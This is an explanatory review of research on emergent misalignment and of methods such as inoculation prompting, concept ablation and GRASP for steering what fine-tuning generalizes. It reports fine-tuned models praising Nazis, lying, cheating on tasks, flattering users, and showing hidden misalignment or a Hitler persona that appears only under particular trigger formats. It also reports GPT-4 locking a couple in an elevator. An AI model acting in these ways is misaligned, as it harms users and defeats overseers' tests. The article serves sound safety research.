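Teaching a system one concept at a time does not determine what else the training will change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". No designer could have listed every such conversation in advance, so preventing the problem requires a way to specify the intended generalization without an example for each case.

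### From insecure code to a villain

The training set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues explain in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the original experiment also had two control sets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure answers but with users requesting them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control set caused broad misalignment in the original tests, so the flawed code alone could not explain the effect.

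Measured rates of misalignment depend on the model and on what researchers count. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on the insecure code. They counted 59.1% of its answers to general questions as misaligned, but 4.0% after removing incoherent answers.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For instance, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery when asked how to make money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that this training drew on something the model already represented, because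 a reward is only a number and conveys much less than a written answer.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal states into separate features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after training, selected the 1,000 that had grown most active, and tested the effect of strengthening each one. Ten had a strong influence on misalignment. Strengthening one of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

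On this account, the designers' concept was "insecure code", but the model learned to act like a character who would write it without warning anyone. Every training example fit both descriptions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and traced them to web text about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's internal states before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned each answer would be. Together, these results are good evidence that training drew on concepts the models already had.

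People would not always predict which concept a model will use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) caused emergent misalignment by training a model on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on answers that expressed popular tastes did not. They suggest that the model associates the odd tastes with malice, a connection few people would make.

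Wang and colleagues found that adding 200 good examples restored a misaligned model's ordinary behaviour, but Dubiński and colleagues found that good examples can also hide misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model seemed aligned in ordinary tests, but when they asked for answers in the format of a Python program, 22.3% were misaligned.

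### Giving reasons as well as rules

The control set with a legitimate purpose suggests another remedy, because it differed from the original set only in the stated reason for the answers, yet the model generalized differently. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, also relies on reasons. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and it tries to explain the rules it keeps. It hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out such rules for itself and to act well in situations the rules don't anticipate. According to Nolan (2026), the company had previously trained its models to follow a list of simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response.

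A reason can settle cases that a rule leaves open. Suppose a system has a rule against giving out home addresses, because strangers could use them to find and harm people. The rule doesn't mention a child's route to school, but the reason clearly covers it. This works only if the system and its designers mean the same thing by the words in the reason. If the system counts only physical injury as harm, it may see nothing wrong with giving an address to someone who wants to send threatening letters.

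The evidence that reasons improve generalization is indirect. When Dubiński and colleagues retested the control set with GPT-4.1, the legitimate purpose did not fully prevent misalignment. The trained model gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of questions framed as preparation for a class, although the prompt stated that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%. In another experiment, they trained models on wrong answers to trivia questions, with or without the written reasoning that had produced them. Including the reasoning reduced misalignment on prompts that resembled the training prompts, but did not eliminate it.

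In these experiments, the reasons came from users or another model, and the researchers did not compare them with plain rules. A more direct test would train one model on examples, a second on the same examples with rules, and a third on the same examples with rules and reasons. Researchers could then compare the models on cases where following a rule would defeat its purpose.

### No vehicles in the park

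In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but it may or may not apply to bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of clear cases surrounded by a "penumbra" of unclear ones, which a judge can't decide from the meaning of the word alone. Lon Fuller replied that a rule's purpose matters even when its words clearly apply. An army truck put on a pedestal as a war memorial would certainly be a vehicle, but the people who wrote the rule might have had no reason to ban it.

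The table shows how two possible reasons for the rule would extend it.

| Case | Ban meant to keep the park quiet | Ban meant to protect people on foot |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy petrol car | Banned | Banned |
| Silent electric car | Allowed | Banned |
| Fast bicycle | Allowed | Banned |
| Truck on a pedestal | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ambulance with its siren on | Banned | Unclear |

Someone who had seen only petrol cars turned away could not tell which of the two reasons was behind the ban. Stating the reason settles whether the ban applies to electric cars and bicycles. But most people would let an ambulance in to save a life, so neither reason covers everything that matters to them.

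*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), by a group based mainly at Princeton University, applies legal ideas about interpretation to AI. It describes an exchange in which GPT-4 played an elevator operator that had to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. After learning of a lockdown during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator to protect them. It later let them out because keeping them there might do more harm.

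He and colleagues then measured how often models disagree about what a rule requires. They took 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and asked five language models whether responses in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85% of them.

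Courts limit such disagreement partly through shared methods of interpretation, such as following the narrow meaning of the text or its broader purpose. He and colleagues wrote instructions for 12 methods of this kind and tested them on five of the most disputed rules. The models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instructions about interpretation. The methods that helped varied by rule.

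Legislatures and government agencies can also rewrite unclear rules. To imitate this, the researchers had a language model revise five rules until a second model gave more consistent judgments under all 12 methods. They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share $p$ of the judgments are "yes", the entropy is

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This measure is 0 when all the judgments agree and 1 when they split evenly. With 12 judgments, a single dissent gives 0.41. The average for a rule about minimizing "overall threats to humanity" was 0.413, and revision reduced it to 0.033.

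A revision can also reduce disagreement by changing what the rule asks for. Another rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, but the revision only forbids them to "promote or condone" it. It is unclear whether a cake recipe satisfies the original rule, since it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly satisfies the revised one. A neutral description of how to torture someone might also satisfy the revised rule. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. However, He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what a rule's author intended. They also note that courts can review each other's interpretations, whereas current methods for training AI systems on written principles have no similar safeguard.

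### Naming the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting is a way to stop a model from generalizing one trait. Designers add an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues first tried this on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training on these answers taught GPT-4.1 to use both Spanish and capitals. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to each example, the trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

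The likely explanation is that the instruction leaves less to learn about Spanish. Suppose $z$ is the model's internal score for answering in Spanish and $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the probability that it does so. The loss on a Spanish example is $-\log p$, and training raises $z$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{d(-\log p)}{dz} = 1 - p$$

If the model would answer in Spanish only 1% of the time, the gap between that probability and 1 is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 99%, the gap falls to 0.01. The instruction doesn't change the probability of capital letters, so the model still learns to use them.

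The same method works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced broad misalignment from insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and the unusual tastes, while the models still learned each narrow behaviour. The meaning of the instruction mattered, because a similar instruction that didn't mention errors in the code didn't have this effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which developers used the method on a larger scale, reducing misalignment by 75–90% in the production training of a model that had learned to cheat on tasks.

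However, the trait can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 3,000 ordinary answers with 90 that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. They then trained new models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten training runs suppressed the Hitler persona in prompts without the instruction, but the persona appeared nearly 100% of the time when the instruction was put back. In some runs, "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought it back, as did an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

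The models had therefore connected the trait partly to the instruction's wording rather than its meaning. Riché and colleagues add that any fixed instruction can have this effect, so part of the method's apparent success may come from testing models without an instruction they saw throughout training. This can't be the whole explanation, since the instruction that didn't mention errors failed. Training a model on answers it wrote itself also helps. In the experiment with wrong trivia answers, this reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment in response to the original instruction from about 22% to about 12%.

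### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the network's internal states during training. It has four steps.

1. Designers fine-tune the model normally and record how its internal states change.
2. They find the directions that account for most of the change. A direction is a weighted combination of the numbers that make up an internal state.
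3. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and picks out the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Designers fine-tune the original model again, this time removing the chosen directions from its internal states throughout training.

Let $h$ be an internal state and let the columns of $Q$ be the chosen directions, each with a length of one and at right angles to the others. The last step replaces $h$ with

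$$h - QQ^{\top}h$$

For example, if $h = (5, 5)$ and the only chosen direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the overlap between them is $5 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.8 = 7$. Subtracting seven times the direction leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose overlap with the direction is zero. The model can't use that direction to fit the examples, so it has to learn the task another way. Designers stop removing the direction once training ends.

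Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list published results for CAFT in which writing insecure code is the skill to preserve. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and wrote insecure code on 93.9% of new coding tasks. With one version of CAFT, those figures fell to 0.5% and 84.8%. With another, which chose features from a sparse autoencoder, they fell to 2.4% and 87.3%.

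Other results for CAFT are less encouraging. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that CAFT only modestly reduced the biases that narrow training left in several models. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), CAFT's inventors found that adding 100 harmless answers to the training data worked as well, so CAFT may be most useful when designers can't change the data.

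A model may also find another way to represent the unwanted trait. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried a related method, which used labelled answers to find a direction and then stopped training from changing the model along it. Misalignment fell to 0.6% after one pass through the training data, but rose to 3.3% after a second. Removing a concept completely can also damage the skill designers want to teach. A model learning to write crime fiction, for instance, needs some concept of a villain.

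CAFT depends on somebody recognizing the unwanted concept from the texts that activate it. This is fairly easy when the texts are about villains, but it would be much harder if a person could see nothing in common among them.

### When the distinction has no name

Riché and colleagues tested three cases in which an instruction could not make the model show the unwanted trait. In one, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher that moves the first letter of each word forward seven places in the alphabet, the second letter eight places, and so on, so "chat" (cat) becomes "jpjd". They wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. They could describe the cipher exactly, but the description didn't enable the model to use it. The other two cases involved hate speech, which the model refused to write, and flattery by a model that had not learned to follow instructions reliably.

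Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in these tests, and CAFT did slightly better. The researchers' own method worked well in all three. They trained an "inoculation adapter", a small set of added weights, on examples that showed only the unwanted trait. They attached the adapter while training the model on the main task and then removed it. People don't have to name the trait, but they do need examples that isolate it.

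Designers can also try to teach a model the missing name. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model about as well as a direct instruction about Spanish, though "You are Alice" had a weaker effect.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, used neologism learning to train a new word from about 1,000 pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without. They used the word as the inoculation instruction, then deleted it from the vocabulary before testing so that users could not type it. One test used a Qwen model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. When prompted with a description of the trait, the model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after inoculation with an English instruction and 0.1% of the time after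 inoculation with the new word.

The new word also worked for cheating on tasks, but it failed for harassment and for agreeing with users' mistakes. Qwen still agreed with 27.4% of wrong answers, compared with 29.8% without inoculation. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides a trait rather than deleting it. An invented word that stays in the vocabulary can have the same weakness as an English instruction. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers trained a "quarantine" word into a model's instructions. Using the word in a prompt raised the model's misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and negating the instruction often didn't prevent this.

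All the traits in the study by Africa and Holmes already had English names, as in most earlier tests of neologism learning, so the results don't show whether a learned word would work for a trait that nobody can describe.

GRASP, a method developed by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, doesn't require anyone to label the unwanted concept. It fine-tunes the model once, finds the strongest single pattern in the changes to each part of the network, and then trains the original model again while blocking further change along those patterns. Anything the model already represented there remains available. The method assumes that the unwanted trait affects every example in much the same way, while the task consists of many different parts. Ignoring an error that shrinks as the training set grows, the match between the pattern it finds and the unwanted one is at least

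$$1 - \frac{2}{s\sqrt{r}}$$

where 1 is a perfect match, $s$ is the strength of the unwanted pattern relative to the task, and $r$ is the number of roughly equal parts in the task. With $s = 5$ and $r = 16$, the match is at least 0.9. With $s = 1$ and $r = 4$, the formula gives 0, so it guarantees nothing.

GRASP eliminated the measured misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but the model still wrote insecure code on 92.3% of tasks. The researchers also trained a model on financial advice from Reddit posts, 70% of which leaned politically right. Ordinary training made the model's answers on other political topics 13.7 percentage points more likely to lean right, and GRASP reduced the increase to 6.1 points.

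This is the best evidence that designers can sometimes block an unwanted generalization without naming it first. But the strongest pattern is not always the unwanted one. If every training answer is both harmful and in French, the strongest pattern could be the use of French, which the designers may want to keep. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that people inspect the patterns and judge which to remove, so somebody may still have to recognize the concept. The researchers also knew which traits to test for afterwards.

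The work of He and colleagues includes no comparable test of written principles, and its rules all used ordinary English. A principle could describe at length a distinction that has no name, but only if whoever wrote it could tell which cases belonged on each side.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested adding the inoculation instruction only to the examples that designers think show the unwanted trait. Leaving the instruction off some examples that did show the trait made the trait more common in ordinary use at every error rate tested, while adding the instruction to harmless examples made little difference. If a trait depends on a distinction that people can't see, they could miss every example of it.
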